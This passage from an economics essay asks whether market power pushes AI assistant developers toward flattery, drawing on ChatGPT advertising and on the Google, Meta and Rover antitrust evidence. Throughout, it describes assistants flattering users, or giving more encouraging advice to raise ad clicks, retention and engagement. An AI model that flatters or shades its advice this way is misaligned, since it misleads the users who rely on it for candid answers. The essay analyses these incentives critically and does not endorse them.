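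### Whether assistants fit the pattern

The market as a whole is not in decline. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users at the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and more than 1.2 billion in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion by the end of November, so sales rose during the year, although they had recently flattened.

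Assistants also deteriorate quickly relative to their competitors. Porter notes that a plant is a poor candidate for harvesting if it soon breaks down without maintenance. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, so a developer that stopped improving its assistant could lose its lead within months. Users who need the best available code or analysis would probably notice.

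An aging model is a better candidate for harvesting. GPT-4o had a small group of devoted users when OpenAI retired it, and a company intent on harvesting might have charged them extra to keep it. The internet may make this strategy more practical. Harrigan (2023), in *Endgame in the Internet Era*, suggests that internet access could prolong demand for obsolete or unfashionable products, though the overall effects are likely to be mixed. Selling access to an old model would not make it less candid, because its behavior stays the same without retraining. But without retraining, nobody would correct any flattery that researchers discovered later.

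Products that are losing to their rivals may not follow the pattern. Few people use Copilot or Meta AI as their main assistant, but Microsoft and Meta are rich and have strategic reasons to stay in the market. Porter considers weak competitors with this kind of backing especially disruptive, because they try desperate measures to improve their position and can afford to keep trying. Such a company might make its assistant more agreeable to win users, in which case competition, rather than protection from it, would make the assistant less candid.

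A developer that can't raise the money to train its next model is the most likely to harvest. It could keep earning for a while from subscribers who haven't yet cancelled, and candor testing might be among the first things it cuts. But its chips would still be useful to other AI companies, so a quick sale might bring in more than a slow decline.

### The user on the verge of leaving

Harvesting is temporary, since it uses up the business. But a monopolist can choose the wrong quality permanently without harming its business. In 1975, the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopolist that sets both price and quality. Such a firm pays attention to customers on the verge of leaving, because they determine how much it can charge. Other customers may care much more about quality, but the firm can't tell how much from prices.

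Suppose a firm has *x* customers who all pay the same price. If it improves quality slightly, it can raise the price by whatever the improvement is worth to the customer who is closest to leaving. The two gains are then

*gain to the firm = x × value to the wavering customer*

*gain to the firm and its customers together = x × value to the average customer*

For the number of customers served, quality is too low if the average customer values it more than an undecided customer does, and too high if the average customer values it less.

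In the invented example below, an assistant has 600 committed users and 400 wavering ones. The developer has to charge everyone the same monthly price, and serving users costs nothing. The last column adds up the most that each of the 1,000 users would pay.

| Assistant | Committed users would pay | Wavering users would pay | Revenue from serving everyone | Revenue from committed users only | Worth to all users |
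|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | $30 | $20 | $20,000 | $18,000 | $26,000 |
| Candid, if wavering users like praise | $33 | $19 | $19,000 | $19,800 | $27,400 |
| Candid, if committed users like praise | $27 | $21 | $21,000 | $16,200 | $24,600 |

If the wavering users like praise, candor would be worth $1,400 a month more to users as a group. The developer still prefers flattery, because it earns $20,000 from a flattering assistant and at most $19,800 from a candid one. If the tastes are reversed, the developer makes its assistant candid and charges $21, although users as a group would pay $1,400 less for it. The committed users dislike the change but stay. (The amounts measure what people would pay, so they don't show whether a user who enjoys praise is better off with it.)

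Consolidation may change who the wavering users are. When several good assistants compete, many wavering users are people who compare assistants and switch between them, whereas a monopolist's wavering users are deciding whether to use an assistant at all. If people who compare assistants care more about accuracy than occasional users do, losing its last rival would push a developer toward flattery. No published study of assistants has measured whether they do.

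Committed users have more influence when they can use a product less without giving it up. Sibly (2007), who studied how each type of customer affects a monopolist's choice of a single quality level, points out that most research since Spence has assumed that every customer buys exactly one unit. That reasonably describes a monthly subscription. But a business that pays for each piece of text it processes can send a tenth of its work elsewhere without leaving, and the developer will notice.

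To correct the monopolist's choice, a regulator would need to know how much the average user values candor. Cancellation records wouldn't show this, because they cover only the people who left.

### Spending less on honesty

A developer sheltered from competition could profit from its assistant's honesty by spending less on maintaining it, selling influence over answers, or encouraging people to use the assistant for longer. These choices have different downsides, and lock-in affects some more than others.

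Cutting honesty work saves a large developer little relative to its earnings. The earlier example used an invented figure of $40 million a year for finding and correcting flattery. Under the harvesting formula, a stable business that earns $10 billion a year before that expense gains from the cut only if it drives away fewer than about 4 in 10,000 users each year. For a developer that earns $80 million, the limit is 10%. Consolidation into larger firms therefore weakens this motive but doesn't remove it, because even the largest developer would gain $40 million a year if nobody noticed the decline in candor.

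Delays may cost more than testing. Suppose a new model would raise annual revenue of $50 billion by 2%. Each week the developer delays release to correct flattery then costs about $19 million, so a two-week delay costs nearly as much as a year of testing. Much of that revenue would come from users who would otherwise choose a competitor's new model. Consolidation therefore reduces this part of the cost of honesty, because a developer with fewer rivals loses less by waiting.

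### Selling influence over answers

Advertisers would pay to have an assistant recommend their products, which would make it less candid. Before it introduced advertising, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from answers, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers.

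OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, may see ads, while people on the more expensive plans do not. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

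ChatGPT uses separate systems to select ads and write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, and a language model also reads the conversation and suggests candidate ads.

The business has grown quickly. By October, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Annualized advertising revenue rose from $1 billion in August to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, though it may not stay that high. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue.

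OpenAI has already loosened some of its original limits on ads. During the first test, it kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. In October it added a more visual format, which it describes in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026). It also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) had predicted something similar from how Google and Facebook introduced their ads, and argued that OpenAI's promises left plenty of room for change.

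None of this shows that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says its measures of user trust have not declined, though its announcements give no figures. An outside study, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), examines who sees the ads.

Advertising can reward flattery even when ads and answers are completely separate. Most ad campaigns in ChatGPT now pay per click or aim for results such as purchases. Suppose a user asks whether to renovate a kitchen, and a builder pays $5 per click on an ad below the answer. If 2% of users click after an encouraging answer and 1% after advice to wait, the encouraging answer earns 10 cents on average and the cautious one earns 5 cents. A developer that compared versions of its assistant by revenue would choose the more encouraging version, even though no advertiser had asked for it.

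OpenAI's promise to optimize answers for helpfulness rules out such a comparison, but outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. Testing accounts with and without ads would reveal an assistant that changes its advice when an ad is present, but not one that training had made more encouraging to all users.

Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) that Claude would remain free of ads, but it did not rule out revisiting the decision. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on its social networks. This gives Meta a reason to keep those conversations going even if no ads appear in them.

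### What users say they would pay to avoid sponsored answers

Zou estimated how much sponsored content bothers people by asking each participant to make six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price, whether answers contained sponsored content, whether staff could read conversations, and whether the company used conversations for training. Participants valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month, keeping staff from reading their conversations at $11.20, and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97.

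For sensitive tasks, the value people placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24, but the value they placed on avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same. If people were mainly worried about biased advice, they should have objected more to sponsorship when the stakes were higher. They may have seen sponsorship as an annoyance instead.

Nobody in the experiment had to pay, so $6.46 is a stated preference and probably a poor guide to what people would spend. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The estimate also excludes cases where participants rejected both plans, and it concerns sponsored content within answers, which is more intrusive than a labeled ad below them.

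Even so, this estimate is much higher than what ads earn per user. At $2 billion a year and 1.2 billion weekly users, ads earn OpenAI about 14 cents per user per month. If only one user in five saw ads, that would be about 70 cents for each user who did. Ads are worth more in the United States, where Zou's participants live, but if their answers were roughly accurate, many of them would lose more from sponsored answers than a developer would gain. A developer could then earn more by selling an assistant without sponsorship. The share of free users who accept fewer messages to avoid ads would be better evidence than a survey, because those users actually give something up.

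### Encouraging longer use

Whether a developer profits from longer conversations depends on how it charges for them. Suppose each message costs 0.2 cents to process, and ads shown to free users bring in an average of 0.5 cents per message. Twenty extra messages a month from a free user then earn the developer 6 cents after costs. The same messages from a subscriber who pays a fixed fee and sees no ads cost the developer 4 cents.

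Flattering subscribers can still be profitable if it makes them less likely to cancel. If 20 friendly messages reduce the chance that a subscriber paying $20 a month cancels this month by one percentage point, they bring in an average of 20 cents of next month's revenue for 4 cents of computing. Lock-in weakens this motive, because a captive subscriber would have stayed anyway. It doesn't weaken the motive to flatter free users so that they see more ads. A monopolist that relied on advertising could therefore have more reason to flatter its users than one that relied on subscriptions.

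OpenAI has made a meaningful promise not to optimize ChatGPT for time spent, but the promise doesn't cover how often people come back, which the company tracks and has tried to increase. An assistant could get more daily visits by being pleasant, without making any conversation longer.

### Doctorow's account of platform decay

The writer Cory Doctorow combines several of these motives in a theory of how online platforms decline, which he calls "enshittification" and explains most fully in his 2025 book of that name. A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they would find it hard to leave. It then makes the service worse for them to benefit business customers, such as advertisers and sellers. Once those customers depend on the platform too, it takes as much value as it can from both groups, leaving them just enough to stay.

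In Doctorow's account, companies have always wanted to exploit their users, but four things used to restrain them: competition, regulation, the bargaining power of tech workers, and users' own tools, such as ad blockers and programs that connect rival services. Consolidation removes competition and also weakens regulation, because a few rich companies can agree on what to ask of the government more easily than a hundred small ones.

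ChatGPT's development fits the beginning of this story. OpenAI offered a generous free service, attracted a huge number of users and then brought in advertisers. The next step would be to worsen the service for the advertisers' benefit, for example by placing paid recommendations inside answers or charging users more to avoid ads.

Some of what Doctorow calls decay may only be the end of a subsidy, which would have to end even if the company had many competitors. As in the two-period model of switching costs, users who got a bargain early and a worse deal later haven't necessarily lost overall. A critic alleging exploitation would have to show that the service had become worse than one a new competitor could profitably offer.

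The theory is also hard to refute. It is based on famous platforms that got worse, with no count of how many stayed good and no estimate of how long decay should take. If a platform still treats its users well, a supporter can always reply that it hasn't reached the later stages yet.

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT during a year in which its share of worldwide web visits fell from 73% to 57%. Users were leaving for competitors, or at least spreading their visits more widely, so OpenAI does not seem to have waited until they were captive. A simpler explanation for the ads is the cost of serving hundreds of millions of nonpaying users, which would apply with or without strong rivals.

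Flattery fits the theory less well than advertising does. Doctorow's typical user knows the service has become worse and stays because leaving would mean losing friends, purchases or customers. A user whose assistant has become more flattering may believe it has improved, and would then stay even if leaving were easy.

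## What happened to quality on platforms with few rivals

Doctorow's theory draws on well-known platforms that got worse. Judges and economists have examined two of those companies, Google and Facebook, in more detail, and a merger of two pet-sitting websites offers a smaller but cleaner test. Some of this evidence shows only that a company could have lowered quality without losing money. That ability is a sign of market power, but it doesn't harm users unless the company uses it.

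### Google's power to make search worse

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google handled about nine in ten American searches. It paid about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android phones, so many people used Google without choosing it.

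Quality here means how well the results answer the searcher's question, which Google measures partly by having trained raters score them. In 2020, the company studied how a large drop in quality would affect its revenue. Judge Mehta found that such a drop "would not result in a significant loss of revenues". *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage alongside its own experiment. Courts often treat a firm's ability to raise prices as evidence of monopoly power. Because people pay nothing to search, Mehta applied the same reasoning to quality and treated Google's ability to lower it without fear of losing users as a sign of monopoly.

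But in the same ruling, Mehta called Google's search engine the best in the industry and credited the company's engineers and steady innovation. He did not conclude that Google had made the search engine worse. Even a monopolist has reasons to improve its product, since a better one attracts more use and discourages new competitors.

Revenue is also an imperfect guide to whether users would leave. Google earns money when people click on ads, and some people who can't find what they want in the ordinary results will click on an ad instead. Suppose worse results led to 2% fewer searches but raised ad revenue per search by 2%. Google's income would hardly change, even though people were searching less.

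The evidence on ad prices is stronger because Google did raise them. Google sells text ads through auctions and sets the rules, and Mehta found that it had changed those rules to raise prices profitably, without considering what its rivals charged. It kept each increase small enough that even advertisers, who watch their spending closely, had trouble telling it from ordinary price fluctuations.

If Google had faced more rivals, advertisers could have moved more of their budgets elsewhere when its prices rose. Mehta found that Google's exclusive deals closed off about half of all searches to competitors and reduced those competitors' incentive to invest. It is harder to say how much better search results would have been with more rivals, because nobody could observe the search engines they might have built.

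### The remedies and the appeals

Mehta decided on remedies a year later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). He refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, but it can still pay Apple to offer it on iPhones, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google must also share some search data with competitors. The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data, because the committee in charge had not settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify.

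The restrictions on contracts also cover Google's Gemini app. They make it harder for Google to shut other assistants out of phones and browsers, so a more candid assistant could still reach users there, as could a more flattering one.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square". Google says Apple and the browser maker Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience and because the deals would earn them the most advertising revenue. Only the first reason concerns quality. A browser maker that shares the revenue could prefer Google even if its users would be just as happy with another search engine.

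The U.S. Department of Justice wants stricter remedies. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on October 21, it argues that Mehta was wrong to reject a ban on Google's payments for default placement. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by then. The two sides jointly asked for a date as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Many outsiders have filed briefs, including OpenAI and three of the economists behind Allcott and colleagues' experiment.

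### Paying people to use Bing

Google says that people use its search engine because it is better, while the government blames the default settings. Allcott and colleagues tested both explanations with 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers. A browser extension recorded the participants' searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. At the start, 96% of them used Google for most searches. The researchers assigned people at random to a control group or to one of three treatments, which had these effects on Google users:

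| Treatment | First response | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with help in setting it | 1.2% chose Bing | |
| Receive $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then choose again without payment | 58% switched | 33% of those who switched kept Bing |
| Receive $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no later instructions | 81% accepted | Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |

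Of the Google users offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% did so, and 33% of those kept it with no further payment. That is about 19% of everyone offered the money. Among users who had not just spent two weeks with Bing, only 1.2% chose it. Two-thirds of the people who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had grown used to it. Many Google users therefore preferred Google partly because they underestimated Bing. But most of those who tried Bing went back to Google, so much of the preference for Google was real.

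The two-day treatment shows the effect of habit more clearly, since people had to act to get Google back. Of those who still used Bing, 38% said they had kept it because they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Applied to the 46% who still used Bing, these answers imply that roughly 17% of all those who had accepted the offer now preferred Bing, and 19% had never changed the setting.

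Allcott and colleagues then estimated a model of how people choose a search engine. They found that switching costs were negligible, but about a third of users gave the choice so little attention that they would stay with the default even if they strongly preferred the alternative. The typical Chrome user would have had to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after some experience with it. Such small amounts can still determine which search engine many people use, because many are close to indifferent. Offering just $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%.

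To test quality directly, the experiment used the browser extension to reverse the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people who received the $10 offer, putting the most relevant last. These people rated the results as clearly worse, yet Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be anything from no loss to a loss of about nine points.

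This result complicates Mehta's inference from Google's internal study. Bing has no monopoly, but it too seems to have lost few users when its results got worse. People may respond weakly to search quality whatever the company's size. If so, Google's ability to lower quality without losing revenue is weaker evidence of monopoly power than it looks. The comparison is rough, since the participants had come to Bing because they were paid to, and the estimate is imprecise. It still suggests that people do not necessarily leave when they notice a decline. An AI developer might likewise keep most of its users even if they noticed that its assistant had become less candid.

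The researchers used the model to predict what several policies would do:

| Policy | Change in market shares | Change in benefit per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Remove switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality | Bing rises from 11% to 24% | +$6 |
| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | A modest gain |
| Make Bing the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | −$73 |
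| Make Bing the default at first, then show a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |

Even if every obstacle were removed, Google would keep about three-quarters of this market. The most effective way to shift market shares without harming users is to have them try the rival before they choose. Sharing Google's data would help much less. The researchers estimate from Bing's records that access to Google's data would raise the share of its results pages that get a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they consider this part of the analysis more speculative.

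The predictions cover only Google and Bing on desktop computers, and the participants were better educated and richer than average. The predictions also don't show whether Google would have improved its results if it had feared losing users. Allcott and colleagues mention stronger incentives to invest as a possible benefit of a less concentrated market but leave them out of the model. Three of the five researchers once worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth has consulted for Google, so the group at least has past ties to both sides of the dispute.

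Trials work for search engines because people can tell within seconds whether a result is useful. After two weeks with a candid assistant, users would mostly have learned that it praises them less, since few of its warnings would have proved right by then. If a regulator made people try several assistants before choosing one, programmers might well end up with more candid assistants, while people asking about their quarrels might end up with more flattering ones.

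### Facebook's privacy terms

Facebook's users also paid no money. In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2019), the legal scholar and former advertising executive Dina Srinivasan argued that they gave up their data in exchange for the service. On this view, closer tracking amounts to a higher price or lower quality. Changes in Facebook's published terms and product show roughly how much it tracked people over the years.

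In Srinivasan's account, Facebook behaved better while it had strong competitors. It opened in 2004, when MySpace and other networks were competing for the same users, and promised not to use cookies to collect private information. In 2007 it introduced Beacon, which recorded what people bought on other companies' websites and told their friends. After users protested, Facebook let them turn Beacon off and later closed it. In 2009, after another protest, the company let users vote on changes to its policies.

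Facebook abolished user votes on its policies in 2012. About 88% of the roughly 670,000 people who took part in the last vote opposed the change, but the result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted. In 2014 the company began using people's activity on other websites to choose their ads, although it had earlier said it would not use its "Like" buttons for this. By then MySpace had collapsed, and Google's attempt at a social network was failing. Srinivasan concludes that Facebook could then impose terms that users had rejected when they had other networks to choose from.

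This is evidence that a dominant company lowered one kind of quality, but it is less certain that the loss of rivals caused the change. Advertising technology was improving, Facebook went public in 2012 and needed revenue, and online companies with plenty of competitors were also tracking people more closely. A stronger test would compare Facebook's terms with those of similar networks that faced more competition over the same years. Beacon may also have failed because of bad publicity and a lawsuit, not because users were about to leave, much as OpenAI withdrew its flattering update before many subscribers could have cancelled.

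The pattern matters for assistants even if its cause is uncertain, because a promise a company makes while competing for users may not last. Critics could compare Facebook's old and new terms, but a developer could train its assistant to be less candid without changing any published document.

### The ruling for Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market in which Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and the small network MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

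The decision depended mostly on who Meta's rivals are now. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the FTC had to show that Meta currently held a monopoly, whatever power it may have had when it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Boasberg found that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube, partly because Meta's apps now show mainly videos that an algorithm recommends. Meta makes the same point on appeal. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta told the court friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's.

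Boasberg also rejected the claim that quality had fallen. The FTC had argued that showing people more ads raised the quality-adjusted price, meaning what users give up for a product of a given quality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, Boasberg found that Meta's apps had continuously improved, that the number of ads was only one aspect of their quality, and that the ads had become better and more relevant. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions* quotes him as writing that an ad that is "attractive, engaging, unobtrusive" and useful burdens the user much less.

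The reasoning is sound as arithmetic. If a user sees ten ads in an hour and each is as annoying as losing 2 cents, the total annoyance is equivalent to losing 20 cents. If the number rises to 15 but better targeting reduces the annoyance to 1.2 cents each, the total falls to 18 cents. The FTC had to prove that the total had risen, which it couldn't do from the number of ads alone. But more relevant ads may require more tracking, so a full calculation would have to include any privacy the user gave up.

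Steady improvement also doesn't show that competition was strong enough. Suppose an app's quality rises from 100 to 120 over ten years but would have reached 130 with stronger competitors. Its users missed out on 10 points of quality. A court can measure the 20-point gain from records, but it has to estimate the 10-point shortfall because the app never faced those competitors.

A similar case about flattery would be even harder to win. People spend more time on apps that please them, so a court that judged quality by how much people enjoyed or used a product might count a more flattering assistant as an improvement. The plaintiff would need to measure how the flattery affected users' decisions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did when they found that it made people's answers less accurate.

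Srinivasan's argument concerns the years before TikTok existed, so the ruling doesn't refute it. TikTok's arrival does show that a strong position can weaken within a few years. But TikTok attracted users with entertaining videos, not stricter privacy. A new competitor pushes rivals to improve the qualities that attract users to it, but not necessarily others. If the next successful assistant wins users with better code or a more charming voice, existing developers will have little new reason to be candid.

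In October 2026, the FTC was still urging the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

### Rover and DogVacay

Neither court case shows what happened to the same users before and after a platform lost a competitor. A merger between two American websites that match dog owners with sitters comes closer to showing this. Rover opened in 2011 and DogVacay in 2012, and they became the two largest such services. In 2017 Rover bought DogVacay and shut it down.

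Such a merger could help or hurt users. With everyone on one site, owners have more sitters to choose from and sitters have more customers, which economists call a network effect. But people who preferred DogVacay lost their first choice. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2024) measured the net effect on quality, meaning how well the service worked for its users, for example whether an owner who looked for a sitter booked one.

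Dog-sitting is a local business, so the three economists could compare cities, as they explain in ProMarket (2021). The merger brought Rover few new users in cities where nearly everyone already used it, but many in cities where the two sites had split the market. Changes that affected every city, such as a rise in dog ownership, should appear in both groups, so the researchers could attribute the remaining difference to the merger. The invented figures below illustrate this with the percentage of owners who find a sitter.

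| Change in owners who find a sitter | City where Rover had 90% of users | City where Rover had 50% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Rover's existing users | +1 point | +5 points |
| DogVacay's former users | −4 points | −4 points |
| Average for the city | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |

Rover's existing users gained four points more in the evenly divided city because of the network effect. But that city also had more DogVacay users, and their losses canceled the extra gain. Users in the two cities therefore did equally well on average, although the merger had changed the evenly divided city far more.

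Farronato and colleagues found that when the pet-sitting platforms Rover and DogVacay merged, Rover's users benefited and DogVacay's users had worse outcomes. On average, consumers were not substantially better off with one combined platform than with two competing ones. *The balance between platform variety and network effects*, a VoxEU article by the same economists, cites earlier studies of two other network businesses, yellow pages and mobile phones, that found competition better than monopoly. Those studies used models to predict what would have happened, whereas the pet-sitting study observed an actual merger.

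Closing DogVacay hurt the users who preferred it, even though the study does not show that Rover made its own service worse. The same could happen if a large developer bought and closed a small assistant whose users had chosen it for its candor. Their loss would be easy to miss in an average, because most people would never have used that assistant. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o had a similar effect inside one company, except that OpenAI could bring the model back when users complained.

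Dog owners on Rover benefit directly when more sitters join, but an assistant's advice doesn't directly improve when more people use it. More conversations may help a developer train its models, though the estimates for Bing suggest that extra data can bring only small improvements. A merger of assistants would therefore probably do less than the pet-sitting merger to make up for the loss of variety. Its main benefit might be that a larger company could spread the fixed cost of testing for flattery over more users.

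### Quality that users can see and quality that pleases them

These cases involve different kinds of quality, and a decline in candor would be harder to detect or punish than most of them.

| Change | Can users notice it? | Can outsiders document it? | Do users object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less relevant search results | Usually within seconds | Yes, by having people rate the results | Yes, though few leave |
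| Small increases in ad prices | Rarely, because auction prices vary anyway | Yes, from company records | Yes, if they find out |
| More tracking | Rarely while using the product | Partly, from published terms | Many do when they learn of it |
| Closing a preferred service | Immediately | Yes | Yes |
| More flattery | Sometimes | Yes, by varying the opinion a user states | Some do, while others enjoy it |

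Of these cases, Google's ad auctions most resemble AI assistants in what customers can see. Advertisers could see each price but not why it had risen, just as a user can read an assistant's praise without knowing how much of it the work deserves. But advertisers dislike paying more, so learning of the increases gave them a reason to look for another seller, whereas a user who learns that an assistant is generous with praise may be content to keep it.

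For the same reason, Google's 2020 study would be hard to interpret if a developer repeated it for candor. Suppose the developer made its assistant more flattering for a random group of users and saw no fall in revenue. The users might be locked in, they might not have noticed, or they might like the change. Only the first of these explanations points to market power. A developer could separate them by telling half of the group how often the assistant sides with its users and offering some people in each half an easy way to move their history to a competitor:

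- If people leave only after learning about the flattery, they had not noticed it before.
- If they leave only when they also get help in moving, switching costs had been holding them.
- If they stay in every case, they probably like the assistant as it is or don't care enough to change.

The public learned of Google's study only because the government sued and the company had to produce its records. The equivalent evidence for assistants includes OpenAI's tests before its April 2025 update. Outsiders would need records like these to learn whether flattery drives away any of a developer's users.
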